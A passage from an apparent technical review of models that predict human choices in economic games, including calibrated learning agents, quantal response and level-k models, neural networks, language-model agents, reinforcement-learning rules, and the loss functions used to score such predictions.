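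A public goods experiment provides better evidence for the habit itself. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) examines data from this experiment, in which groups of four played 20 rounds. Each player had 40 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token returned 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it. A player who cares only about money would give nothing, while the group's total is highest when everyone gives everything. Contributions peaked at prominent numbers such as 5 and 10, neither of which is a benchmark in that game.

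The same data suggest another gap in the model. Most players changed their contribution by less than 5 tokens from one round to the next, and they raised it about as often as they lowered it. KL divergence cannot express this reluctance to make big changes, because it ignores how far apart actions are. If a firm's prior puts all its probability on an output of 20, the divergence is infinite whether the firm moves to 21 or to 32.

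Evans, Ardon and Ganesh propose replacing KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, the distance is 1 for a move to 21 and 12 for a move to 32. They calculated the Wasserstein distance on the recorded contributions but did not train agents with it, so nobody yet knows whether it would lower the errors in the table.

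### The cobweb market

Evans and Ganesh compare distributions of market prices in this game and choices in the others. The six markets give 300 prices. The calibrated agents reproduce both the average price and the excess volatility, and their error of 0.01 is half that of the equilibrium.

This supports the claim that limited reasoning can generate volatility without outside shocks. But many different sets of forecasts lead to the same price. Six forecasters who each make moderate, independent errors could produce the same spread of prices as six who make small errors in the same direction. Matching prices is therefore weaker evidence about individual behaviour than matching choices.

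A distribution of prices also has no time order, so the error measure would not penalise agents for missing the fall in volatility that occurred in the experiment as subjects gained experience. Agents with a fixed policy and fixed costs do not keep learning, so they have no obvious way to reproduce that fall.

### The missing comparisons

The table compares a model with two fitted parameters to two predictions that have none. Evans and Ganesh did not compare their agents with a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) or a level-k model, although researchers had already applied such models to two of the three experiments. Chen and colleagues fitted a QRE to the same orders that Evans and Ganesh use. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* applied a level-k model to Cournot data, and Evans and Ganesh followed its grouping of Fouraker and Siegel's experiments. *Market Concentration and Incentives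 to Collude* reports that a modified QRE, in which each action's probability depends on how likely it is to be the best response, fits Cournot data better than the standard one.

Without these comparisons, the table shows that people are not perfectly rational, which earlier experiments had established, but not that learning agents predict behaviour better than simpler models of limited rationality. It also lacks a chance baseline, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from spreading probability over many actions.

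The evidence for heterogeneity has a similar gap. Evans and Ganesh report that the best setting never had μ = 0 or σ* = 0, and conclude that both processing costs and differences between agents are useful. They do not report the test error with the spread fixed at zero, so the benefit of heterogeneity could be large or negligible. The best settings alone are weak evidence of a benefit, because 30 of the 36 populations with a positive μ have some spread. If spread made no difference and the best setting for each of the four games were drawn at random from those 36, there would still be about a 48% chance that all four had some spread.

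Evans and Ganesh do not report the error at σ* = 0, although they had already trained the populations needed to measure it. Agents with a uniform prior and identical costs are their own approximation to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), so this error would have shown roughly how much their method improves on that older model.

### Calibrating while the agents learn

A grid works for two parameters, but with three values for each of 23 parameters it would have about 94 billion cells. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) introduced supertypes and a method that calibrates that many parameters in a single training run.

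They simulated a market in which 5 to 10 merchants compete for 500 customers. The 23 parameters set how likely each kind of merchant is to be connected to each group of customers, and how much stock it tolerates. A second reinforcement-learning agent, the calibrator, adjusts these parameters in small steps while the merchants learn. It observes the current values and receives a higher reward when the market comes closer to the calibration targets. The calibrator learns more slowly than the merchants, so they have time to adapt to each change.

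Vadori and colleagues compared their calibrator with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the parameters tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. Their calibrator matched the targets more accurately, and training was steadier. Bayesian optimisation sometimes jumped to very different parameters before the merchants could adapt. In one experiment, a merchant's earnings settled below zero, although it could have earned zero by doing nothing.

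The calibration targets were market shares and transaction sizes, and the merchants were fully rational apart from their risk preferences. The study therefore supports the calibration method but provides no evidence on whether the agents resemble people.

It also includes a proof that agents sharing one network reach an equilibrium if the game has a score, something like skill, that rises whenever a player finds a policy that earns more than the one everybody is using. Without processing costs, the two-firm Cournot market has no such score. When both firms produce 22, one of them gains by switching to 17, earning 14.28 cents instead of 14.08. When both produce 17, one gains by switching to 22, earning 18.48 cents instead of 17.68. The score would therefore have to be higher at 17 than at 22 and also higher at 22 than at 17. The agents can still settle if they adjust gradually, but the proof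 does not guarantee it for Evans and Ganesh's application.

Evans and colleagues applied the idea of a learning calibrator to processing costs in ADAGE, their two-layer framework. In the cobweb market, an outer agent sets μ and σ while the producers learn to forecast, and each producer knows only its own cost. The table shows the resulting errors on the experimental prices.

| | Equilibrium | Rational learners | ADAGE |
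|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.007 |

These results agree with the cobweb row in Evans and Ganesh's table, including the poor performance of the rational learners. However, Evans and colleagues measured the errors on samples drawn from the same prices they used for calibration, so the results are not a test on new data. They also did not run the grid search alongside, so we cannot tell from the comparison which procedure is better.

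They define the calibrator's reward as the negative gap between a simulated price and an experimental one. This reward works only if it compares whole distributions of prices. If it compared one randomly drawn experimental price with one simulated price, and both followed bell curves with the same mean, it would favour prices that vary too little. With the variance of 2.6 found in the experiment, equally volatile simulated prices would differ from the experimental ones by 1.8 on average, while steady equilibrium prices would differ by only 1.35. The calibrator would learn to remove the volatility it was supposed to reproduce.

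Evans and colleagues also tried fitting a separate cost for each of the six producers. This fitted better than the equilibrium but worse than a distribution of costs. They argue that no single cost can describe a simulated producer, because each one stands for many different subjects. This is a better argument for supertypes than the saving in parameters, which is small in laboratory games because a distribution needs two numbers and a two-firm market has only two individual costs. Replacing the outer agent with a Bayesian optimiser also gave a worse fit, although they had left the optimiser's settings at their defaults.

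### Fitting by likelihood

Economists usually estimate a QRE by maximum likelihood, as Chen and colleagues did for the capacity game. The payoffs in the logit formula depend on how everyone else plays, which depends on the parameter being estimated, so the researcher has to solve for the equilibrium again for each candidate value.

Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, did this with learning agents for road traffic, where vehicles have continuous controls and react to one another. They used precision instead of processing cost. For each of seven precisions from 1 to 20, they trained the simulated drivers for 50,000 iterations and calculated the probability of 10,000 recorded human trajectories under the resulting policies. They then refined the best value with a search that briefly retrained the drivers at each step. The grid took 56 GPU-hours and the refinement another 10.

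The best-fitting precision averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across traffic scenarios. It was about 9.1 for merging onto a highway and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic. Fitting each scenario separately improved the likelihood score by 6% over a fixed precision of 10. The fitted value changed with the task, which matters for the idea that processing cost measures a person's skill. When Pham and colleagues applied the precision from one driving dataset to another, the score worsened by 8%. Refitting on the second dataset gave a precision of 6.8.

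They also ran the comparison missing from Evans and Ganesh's results. Giving every driver a precision of 8 produced a score of 0.847 on a driving benchmark, and drawing precisions from a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 3 raised it slightly, to 0.863. But the benchmark measures how well a separate self-driving program performs in the simulated traffic, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the varied drivers behave more like people.

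## Models fitted directly to people's choices

Evans and Ganesh used human choices to set only two numbers, the mean and the spread of their agents' processing costs. Simulated reward determined the rest of the agents' behaviour. Other researchers let human choices determine as much of the model as possible. They argue that nobody then has to decide in advance what people want or how their reasoning falls short. If subjects like round numbers or want to beat their rival, a flexible enough model can learn the habit from the data. Such a model is useful even to economists who prefer theories, because its accuracy on new games shows how much regular behaviour the theories miss.

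### Ninety thousand one-shot choices

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They recruited 4,900 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 4,673 finished. Each played 20 games with two actions per player, against a new stranger each time, and saw no results until the end. Their 93,460 choices were all first attempts at an unfamiliar game.

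A program generated the games by drawing whole-number payoffs between 1 and 50. It discarded games such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires players to randomise. The data include 2,416 games, counting the two players' sides of each payoff table separately, which is 17 times as many as Wright and Leyton-Brown had collected.

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from a game's eight payoffs, the share of people choosing each action. They treated its accuracy as the best achievable when calculating completeness, which is a model's improvement over random guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement. They tested every model on games it had not been trained on.

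| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| QRE | 76.5% |
| Level-1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with networks setting both noise levels for each game | 96% |
| Networks setting the mix of reasoning levels as well | 97% |
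| Neural network alone | 100% by definition |

The figure for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy relative to the others because it uses only the share of variation between games that the model explains. The other percentages average that share with squared error. The squared error of Nash equilibrium was 0.163, almost twice the 0.088 of random guessing. An equilibrium without randomising predicts that everybody makes the same choice, so its squared error is large when many people choose something else.

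A one-parameter model, level-1 with noise, closes more than three quarters of the gap. In this model, a player assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose either action and tends to choose the action with the higher average payoff. Adding risk aversion, so that each extra point is worth slightly less than the one before, raises the figure to 82%. Models whose parameters stay the same in every game level off at about 86%. The network predicts better than they do, which shows that people also respond to features of the games that these models leave out.

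### Noise that depends on the game

To find out what the network had learned, Zhu and colleagues kept the structure of the level-k models and replaced their fixed parameters with small networks. One network took a game's payoffs as input and produced the player's own noise level for that game. Another took the same payoffs and produced the noise level the player expects from the opponent.

A model with one λ for all games predicts too few errors in games where people choose noisily and too many in games where they choose consistently.

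Most of the improvement came from letting the player's own noise vary between games, which on its own brought the level-2 model to 94%. When only the noise the player expects from the opponent varied, the model reached 74%, worse than when both were fixed. How reliably people pick their own better action seems to change more from game to game than how much they trust the other player to do the same.

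With only two actions, a noise level fitted separately to each game could match any share above one half for the action the model favours. On held-out games, however, the networks have to infer the noise from the payoffs. In a second test, on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, the fixed-parameter level-2 model had a squared error of 0.016, and the version with all three networks had half that.

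Zhu and colleagues interpret the noise as a sign of complexity. They looked for properties of the payoff table that go with noisy choices, using a regression that drops features with little predictive value. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They chose more noisily when their own payoffs varied a lot, when reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when the actions involved a trade-off.

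The trade-off measure compares how much the payoffs of two actions differ in each column with how much they differ on average. Suppose action A pays 30 or 10, depending on the opponent, and action B pays 10 or 28. Against an opponent who picks each column half the time, A pays 1 point more on average, but choosing A means gaining 20 in one column and losing 18 in the other. If A pays 21 or 19 and B pays 20 or 18, A's average advantage is still 1 point, but A is better in both columns. The measure is 18 in the first case and 0 in the second.

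Other evidence weakly supports the interpretation. People took longer over games that scored higher on the resulting complexity index (correlation 0.21), and in the follow-up experiment they were less sure that they had chosen well in those games (correlation 0.24). Each correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation.

Fairness could also explain part of the pattern. The feature with the largest weight in the index was how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. Players who notice such an advantage may give some of it up to be fair, and this generosity would appear as noise in the model. Another possible explanation is a statistical distortion. Golman found that in mixed populations the best-fitting single λ rises with the gap between the payoffs. Zhu and colleagues modelled differences between games but not between people, so this distortion could account for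 some of the extra noise in games with widely varying payoffs.

In either case, a λ estimated in one game may be wrong for the next. Evans and Ganesh avoided the problem by calibrating their agents separately for each game, which requires human data from each game.

### A learned first guess and one step of reasoning

Zhu's network accepts only games with two actions per player. GameNet, which Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built in 2016, is more flexible. It applies the same operations to every cell of a payoff table, so it can handle tables of any size, and swapping two rows swaps the corresponding predictions. One part of GameNet learns how level-0 players behave, and a second part adds layers of strategic reasoning.

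D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) showed in *ElementaryNet* that this division of labour does not hold, by proving that GameNet's level-0 part can itself reason strategically. It can find the column containing the opponent's highest possible payoff, assume the opponent will choose it, and respond. A researcher who studies the trained level-0 part to learn about people's unreflective habits might therefore be looking at strategic reasoning.

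Their own network, ElementaryNet, cannot both predict an opponent's move and respond to it, because it first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to a single number, such as the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their difference. Predicting the opponent's move requires the opponent's payoffs, and responding to it requires the player's own. Both cannot be recovered from a single number, since a sum of 10 could mean 9 for the player and 1 for the opponent, or the reverse. The model averages the predictions of several such networks, each using one kind of number.

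D'Eon and colleagues tested the networks on 26,553 observations of 366 games from 12 experimental studies, most of which Wright and Leyton-Brown had also used. ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters. It performed as well as GameNet once they added a single level of players who respond, with errors, to its predictions. This is good evidence that people in these games think about their opponents, because a very flexible model that could not represent this reasoning predicted poorly. The network performed almost equally well whether it chose how to combine the two payoffs or used four fixed combinations taken from earlier theories.

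Adding a second or third level of reasoning made ElementaryNet's predictions noticeably worse. D'Eon and colleagues suspect overfitting. Even 366 games was a small dataset for models like these, since the error depended heavily on how the games were split between training and test sets. The team repeated the whole procedure 250 times to get stable averages, which took 16 years of processor time.

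### Language models playing games that no one has played

A language model has learned something about people from large amounts of text, and it can read the rules of a new game. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to use these abilities to build a predictor that needs very little experimental data. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The starting point was a game by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. About three quarters of the 108 students in the original experiment chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

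Without special instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts. Manning and Horton then wrote ten short instructions, most describing how many steps ahead the player thinks, and found the mixture of instructed agents that best matched the students' choices. Agents who vary between one and three steps made up nearly half of the mixture, and agents who vary between zero and five made up another third. The mixture reduced the KL divergence between the students' choices and the model's from 2.7 to 0.3.

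They tested the mixture on two variants of the game with different bonuses, which they had not used for fitting. The divergence was 0.15 in one variant, against 0.93 for GPT-4o without instructions, and 0.28 in the other, against 0.95. Such a test is needed because a mixture can fit the original game and still predict the variants badly. Ten agents with instructions like "always pick 17", weighted to match the students, fitted the original game perfectly, but they made the same choices whatever the rules and predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

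The main experiment differed much more from the original. Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, which produced 883,320 different games. In some games both players can win the bonus, and in others only one can. They drew 1,500 games at random and collected choices from 4,249 people on Prolific, about three per game. They had fixed the agents' weights months earlier.

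The table shows how much more probability the instructed agents gave to people's choices than each alternative did, as a geometric mean per choice.

| Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 |

The agents predicted people's choices better than both theories, but so did random guessing. Treating every number as equally likely gave people's choices about 1.2 times the probability that the cognitive hierarchy did, and 1.1 times the probability that equilibrium did, even though the equilibrium predictions already included 20% random choice. The fairest measure of the agents' success is their improvement over random guessing, which is modest. In a game with ten numbers, it is like giving a person's choice a probability of 12% instead of 10%.

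The cognitive hierarchy model may have done badly partly because of the value chosen for its one parameter, the average number of reasoning steps. Manning and Horton used the value that Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested, which is about twice the estimate from Wright and Leyton-Brown's data. A lower value would have added more random play and probably improved the predictions. But the comparison is realistic, because a forecaster with no data from a new game has to take the value from elsewhere.

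### Learning from one round to the next

None of the models above describes how people change as they play. Erev and Roth's tradition of reinforcement learning does, and in a much simpler way than the networks that Evans and Ganesh train. Roth and Erev published its basic rule in 1995. Every action has a propensity, a positive number that represents how strongly past success has reinforced it. The steps in each round are:

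1. Choose an action with probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities.
2. Observe the payoff from that action.
3. Add the payoff to that action's propensity and leave the others alone.

For example, a firm in the two-firm Cournot market might choose between 15 and 20 units. Both propensities start at 10, so it is equally likely to choose either.

| Round | Firm's output | Rival's output | Profit (cents) | Propensity for 15 | Propensity for 20 | Chance of choosing 20 next |
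|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 72% |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 26 | 51% |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 25 | 34 | 58% |

Any positive payoff, even a disappointing one, makes the action that earned it more likely, so if the firm produces 20 and earns only 8 cents, it becomes more likely to produce 20 again. As the propensities grow, each new payoff has less effect, so behaviour changes quickly at first and then settles, as it often does in experiments. A player can follow the rule without knowing anything about the rival or the payoff formula. Payoffs cannot be negative, so for games with losses a modeller first subtracts the lowest possible payoff from every payoff.

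The firm in the example also ignored something useful. In the third round, producing 15 would have earned 9 cents instead of 8. Subjects who can read their profits from a printed table, as Fouraker and Siegel's could, may well notice. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction, which lets a model include such forgone payoffs to any degree. Each action j has an attraction A_j, which changes after round t as follows:

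N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

A_j(t) = [ φ·N(t−1)·A_j(t−1) + w_j·π_j(t) ] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is what action j earned, or would have earned, against what the others did. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for all others. φ discounts old experience. N counts past experience, and ρ determines whether attractions add up over time (ρ = 0) or behave like averages (ρ = φ). The logit formula then turns attractions into choice probabilities.

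With δ = 0, only actual payoffs count, as in the Roth-Erev rule. With δ = 1, the player weighs actual and forgone payoffs equally, which amounts to forming beliefs from the rival's past choices and responding to those beliefs. The table applies the formula to the same three rounds, with attractions that start at zero and add up without fading, and λ = 10 cents.

| δ | Attraction of 15 | Attraction of 20 | Chance of choosing 20 next |
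|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 24 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 32 | 62% |
| 1 | 39 | 40 | 52% |

At δ = 0 the firm prefers 20 mainly because it tried 20 twice. At δ = 1 the preference almost disappears, since the two outputs would have earned nearly the same over the three rounds.

Erev and Roth examined twelve published games in which the only equilibrium requires players to randomise. In some games subjects moved quickly to equilibrium, and in others they stayed far from it. Simulated players who followed simple learning rules for the same number of rounds as the subjects reproduced the main trends in both kinds of game. Other studies found similar results for coordination games, games between teams, and games in which players move in turn. Equilibrium cannot describe such trends, because it predicts the same behaviour in the first round as in the last. Agents that have finished training cannot describe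 them either. Evans and Ganesh used such agents in the cobweb market, where real prices became calmer over time.

The rules fail where players need to look ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, they predict that cooperation will decline, but in Rapoport and Chammah's experiment it grew. They also fail when subjects see only the payoff of the action they chose. A simple learner that has bad luck with a risky option stops choosing it, and so never learns that it is good on average. People make this mistake much less often, apparently because they explore on purpose. Erev and Roth argue that both problems shrink in larger groups, where no single player can teach the others much and everybody can see what the alternatives earn.

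### Neural networks on repeated games

Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, tried to predict each player's next move, which is harder than predicting averages. Their data came from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura with 12 two-by-two games, each with a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. The games ran for 200 rounds in 108 separate sessions of eight players. Dropping the first and last ten rounds left 155,520 actions to predict.

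For each game, they trained a network on the other 11 and tested it on the one left out. The input was the two players' moves in the last 20 rounds, without payoffs. The best design was a convolutional network, which detects short recurring patterns in a sequence. It predicted 79.5% of moves correctly and did better than Nash equilibrium, QRE, three other equilibrium concepts, an Erev-Roth learning rule and the learning rule that had won an earlier comparison. Its advantage over the learning rules makes sense, because those rules shift their probabilities gradually and so would never predict the next move of someone who alternates between two actions.

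However, much of the accuracy comes from players' habit of repeating their previous move. Another kind of network scored 74.5%, which Kolumbus and Noti describe as similar to the rule of always predicting a repeat. The best network therefore improved on that rule by about five percentage points. A player who always gave the best reply to its forecasts would have earned 87.5% of the most that was possible in hindsight. A player who knew exactly how often the opponents chose each action overall, but not the order, would have earned 78.3%.

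Adding the payoffs to the input helped only when the network had a short history of play. With more than 11 rounds of history, the network did better without them. Predictions were worse when the network was trained on the test game than when it was trained on the other 11 games, probably because the test game alone provided much less data. Habits in repeated play seem to carry over well from one game to another, at least among 12 games of the same type.

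Although the network had not trained on the game it was tested on, it still needed the players' recent moves in that game. It can forecast round 50 from rounds 30 to 49, but it cannot predict how people will behave in a game that nobody has started. Since it does not use payoffs, it also cannot predict the effect of changing them until people have reacted to the change.

### Programs found by automated search

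Neural networks give little insight into why people choose as they do. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for models that predict as well as neural networks and that a person can read. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score best.

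The data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer opponents, making 129,087 choices in all. Seven opponents followed fixed patterns, such as usually playing the move that beats the human's last one. The other eight looked for patterns in the human's play and exploited them.

The search began with a program that played each move a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each new program could have at most ten adjustable numbers. Programs scored well if they predicted human choices in games not used to set those numbers and had short, simple code. Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the games and kept the other half for the final comparison.

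All the fitted models predicted people's choices much better than equilibrium did. The best program was significantly more accurate than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, which kept separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. It was about as accurate as a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences. For each method, Wang and colleagues reported whichever of three attempts scored best on the final test data, so all the scores are probably slightly too high.

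They then picked the simplest program that came close to the best score. It describes a player as follows:

- The player keeps a value for each move, given their own previous move and the opponent's recent moves, and adjusts it after each result.
- Pleasant and unpleasant surprises change these values at different speeds, and old values fade.
- The player tracks how often the opponent has chosen rock, paper and scissors, and uses this to anticipate the next move.
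- The player has a bias toward repeating their own last move.

Much of this also appears in Roth and Erev's model and in experience-weighted attraction, although the search could have chosen something else. The player in the program does not track which move the opponent tends to make after a given move. This fits the finding that people won no more often than chance against the three most complicated fixed patterns. Wang and colleagues offer the program as a hypothesis that fits the data and do not claim that people think this way.

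Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, two language models, played the same opponents and won more often than people did. The programs evolved to describe them did track such sequences. The program for humans predicted the language models' choices less accurately than their own programs did, and vice versa. A language model that plays without instructions is therefore a poor stand-in for a person, as Manning and Horton also found when GPT-4o kept choosing 19.

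### The data these models need

Collecting choices has become cheap. Zhu and colleagues spent about $9,300 on basic payments to 4,673 people. It is harder to cover enough different games, because a network can learn how behaviour depends on payoffs only from many games with different payoffs. Two-by-two games suit this approach because a participant can finish 20 of them in ten minutes. A cobweb market takes six people and 50 periods to produce one series of prices, so a thousand markets with different equations would need 6,000 people, each staying much longer. Evans and Ganesh had four games, far too few to train a network to predict behaviour in a fifth.

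A fitted model is also limited by the form of its training data. Zhu and colleagues' network takes exactly eight payoffs as input, so it cannot accept a third action. ElementaryNet accepts payoff tables of any size, but not a market in which prices depend on chance and on earlier rounds. Manning and Horton wanted to compare their agents with a model trained on past games but gave up the idea, partly because they lacked a large enough dataset and partly because a new bonus rule would have required retraining the model.

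Choices in a game can depend as much on who plays as on the rules. Manning and Horton repeated the 11-20 game on Prolific with numbers from 1 to 10. Level-k reasoning predicts the same pattern of choices in both versions, shifted down by 10. The students in the original game had most often requested 17, equivalent to 7 in the new version, but the Prolific participants most often chose 8 and spread their choices more evenly. The agents predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices did.

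Agents trained on simulated reward avoid some of these problems, because they can learn any game whose rules can be programmed. They still need a processing cost before they can predict human play, and if that cost depends on the game, researchers have to estimate it for games that have no data. One possible way is to use the complexity index, which calculates the expected noise from the payoffs alone. So far it covers only two-by-two games, where it explains about a third of the variation in the noise levels the network assigned.

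## How prediction error is measured, and against what

Evans and Ganesh scored their agents by mean squared error, while Wright and Leyton-Brown scored models by likelihood. The two measures can rank models differently. Either score means little without some idea of how well a blind guess and the best possible model would score.

### Four loss functions

A loss function turns a prediction and a set of observed choices into one number, which is lower for better predictions. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists seven that behavioural game theorists commonly use. Four of them matter here. In their formulas, f(a) is the predicted probability of action a, p(a) is the share of subjects who chose it, and n is the number of choices.

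- Error rate: Σ_a p(a)·(1 − f(a)), the average probability that the prediction gave to actions other than the chosen one.
- Negative log-likelihood: −n Σ_a p(a) ln f(a). A lower value means that the prediction made the observed choices more probable.
- Brier score: for each choice, compare the prediction with a distribution that puts all its probability on that choice, add up the squared gaps, and average over the choices.
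- Squared L2 error: Σ_a (f(a) − p(a))², which compares the prediction with the observed shares directly.

Suppose that firms in the two-firm Cournot market can produce only 15, 20 or 25 units, and that out of ten subjects, three choose 15, six choose 20 and one chooses 25. The table gives the scores of four predictions. The QRE prediction is the logit QRE with a λ of about 1.44 cents.

| Prediction for 15, 20 and 25 | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | Squared L2 |
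|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| QRE: 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.60 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Uniform guess: 33% each | 0.67 | 10.99 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Observed shares: 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.54 | 8.98 | 0.54 | 0 |

Nash equilibrium has the lowest error rate of the four, lower even than the observed shares, because the error rate is lowest when a prediction puts all its probability on the most common choice. Nash equilibrium comes last on the other three measures.

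The score is infinite because the likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities of the subjects' choices. The equilibrium gives 15 and 25 a probability of zero, so one subject choosing either makes the product zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. The score would also be infinite if 999 of 1,000 subjects had produced 20 and one had produced 25, although the squared L2 error would then be only 0.000002.

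Wright and Leyton-Brown avoided this by assuming that players sometimes choose at random. In the example, equilibrium with 1% random choice has a negative log-likelihood of 22.9, much worse than the uniform guess. With 60% random choice, the best-fitting amount, its negative log-likelihood falls to 9.5, better than the QRE's. D'Eon and colleagues object that this fix adds an important parameter and that the original theory is no longer being tested.

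They also found such disagreements in real data. In one version of the traveller's dilemma, 76% of subjects named the equilibrium number. Compared with a level-k model and a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, Nash equilibrium ranked first on error rate, last on the likelihood measures, and in the middle on the Brier score and squared L2 error. In a version with a smaller penalty, only 8% named the equilibrium number, but the log-likelihood loss of Nash equilibrium was infinite in both versions.

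### Axioms for a loss function

D'Eon and colleagues propose five axioms for error measures, meant to be hard to dispute. Most of them build on a definition of when one prediction is clearly better than another. For every action, the better prediction's probability must lie between the other prediction's probability and the observed share, inclusive, and for at least one action it must be strictly closer to the observed share.

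| Axiom | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better match to the observed shares has a lower loss | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clearly better match to the true probabilities has a lower expected loss | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the shares matter, not the number or order of the choices | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If new data are clearly closer to the same prediction, its loss falls | No | No | No | Yes |
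| A perfect match has a loss of zero | No | No | No | Yes |

Log-likelihood fails the first two axioms because its loss can be infinite. Suppose 1% of subjects choose the first of three actions, 19% the second and 80% the third. A prediction of 0%, 20% and 80% is nearly right, and a prediction that everybody will choose the second action is badly wrong, but both have an infinite loss. Log-likelihood fails the third axiom because it adds up over choices, so doubling the number of subjects doubles the loss even if the shares stay the same.

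The Brier score fails the fourth axiom in a less obvious way. If a model predicts that 60% of people will defect and 60% do, its Brier score is 0.48. If 90% defect in another experiment, the score improves to 0.36, although the prediction is now wrong. The squared L2 error rises from 0 to 0.18. The Brier score is an average of scores for individual choices, and D'Eon and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can satisfy the fourth axiom.

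Even the sum of absolute gaps between predicted and observed shares can lead a researcher to choose a slightly less accurate model. If two thirds of people defect and an experiment has ten subjects, the expected loss is 0.235 for a prediction of 70% and 0.243 for a prediction of the true probability.

D'Eon and colleagues then describe a family of losses that satisfies all five axioms. Take a strictly convex function b on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose slope stays finite, and calculate

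Σ_a [ b(p(a)) − b(f(a)) − b′(f(a))·(p(a) − f(a)) ]

With b(x) = x², each term becomes (p(a) − f(a))², so the sum is the squared L2 error. With b(x) = x ln x, the sum is the KL divergence, which does not satisfy the axioms because the slope of x ln x is infinite at zero. The axioms allow more than one loss. With b(x) = x³, for example, each term is (p(a) − f(a))²·(p(a) + 2f(a)), so errors on common actions weigh more. D'Eon and colleagues recommend squared L2 because it is the only commonly used loss that satisfies the axioms, and Evans and Ganesh cite their work for this choice.

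Like KL divergence, squared L2 does not depend on how far apart two actions are. D'Eon and colleagues also restrict their argument to a finite set of actions and acknowledge that some of the axioms are poorly motivated for continuous quantities. Their argument therefore does not cover the cobweb market, where Evans and Ganesh compare prices.

### The case for likelihood

A general argument for scoring by likelihood is the likelihood principle, under which the likelihood contains all the information in the data about which candidate model generated them, if one of them did. Wright and Leyton-Brown argued more simply that a model that predicts probabilities should be judged by the probability it gave to what people did.

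D'Eon and colleagues answer that the principle assumes the true distribution is among the candidates. This assumption usually fails because a model with two or three parameters only approximates behaviour. Two of these colleagues, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown, were among those who did most to establish likelihood as the score for models of one-shot games. They now advise against reporting it, but do not object to using it for fitting.

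The objections to the log-likelihood are narrower than they appear in the table. Dividing it by the number of choices and subtracting the entropy of the data turns it into a KL divergence, which satisfies the third and fifth axioms. The remaining objection is that the loss can be infinite, which happens only when a model gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If every prediction gives every action a positive probability, the proof for the bounded family also works for the KL divergence. QRE and agents whose networks end in a softmax always meet this condition. The dispute therefore matters most for Nash equilibrium and for level-k models without errors.

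Likelihood is also much more sensitive than squared L2 to errors in predicting rare actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 subjects choose an action, and one model predicts 2% while another predicts 0.01%. Their squared L2 errors are both about 0.00020. But the likelihood of the data under a model that predicted the correct 1% would be 23 times higher than under the first model and about 5 × 10¹⁵ times higher than under the second. For predicting how much a market will produce, the two wrong models are about equally good. For predicting a rare action that does great damage, such as a panic sale, the second is far worse, though its squared L2 error is almost the same.

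### Completeness

Even a good loss function gives numbers that are hard to read on their own. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed placing a model between a naive prediction and the best achievable one:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E is the expected loss on new data. A model that does no better than the naive prediction scores 0%, and one that captures all the predictable variation scores 100%.

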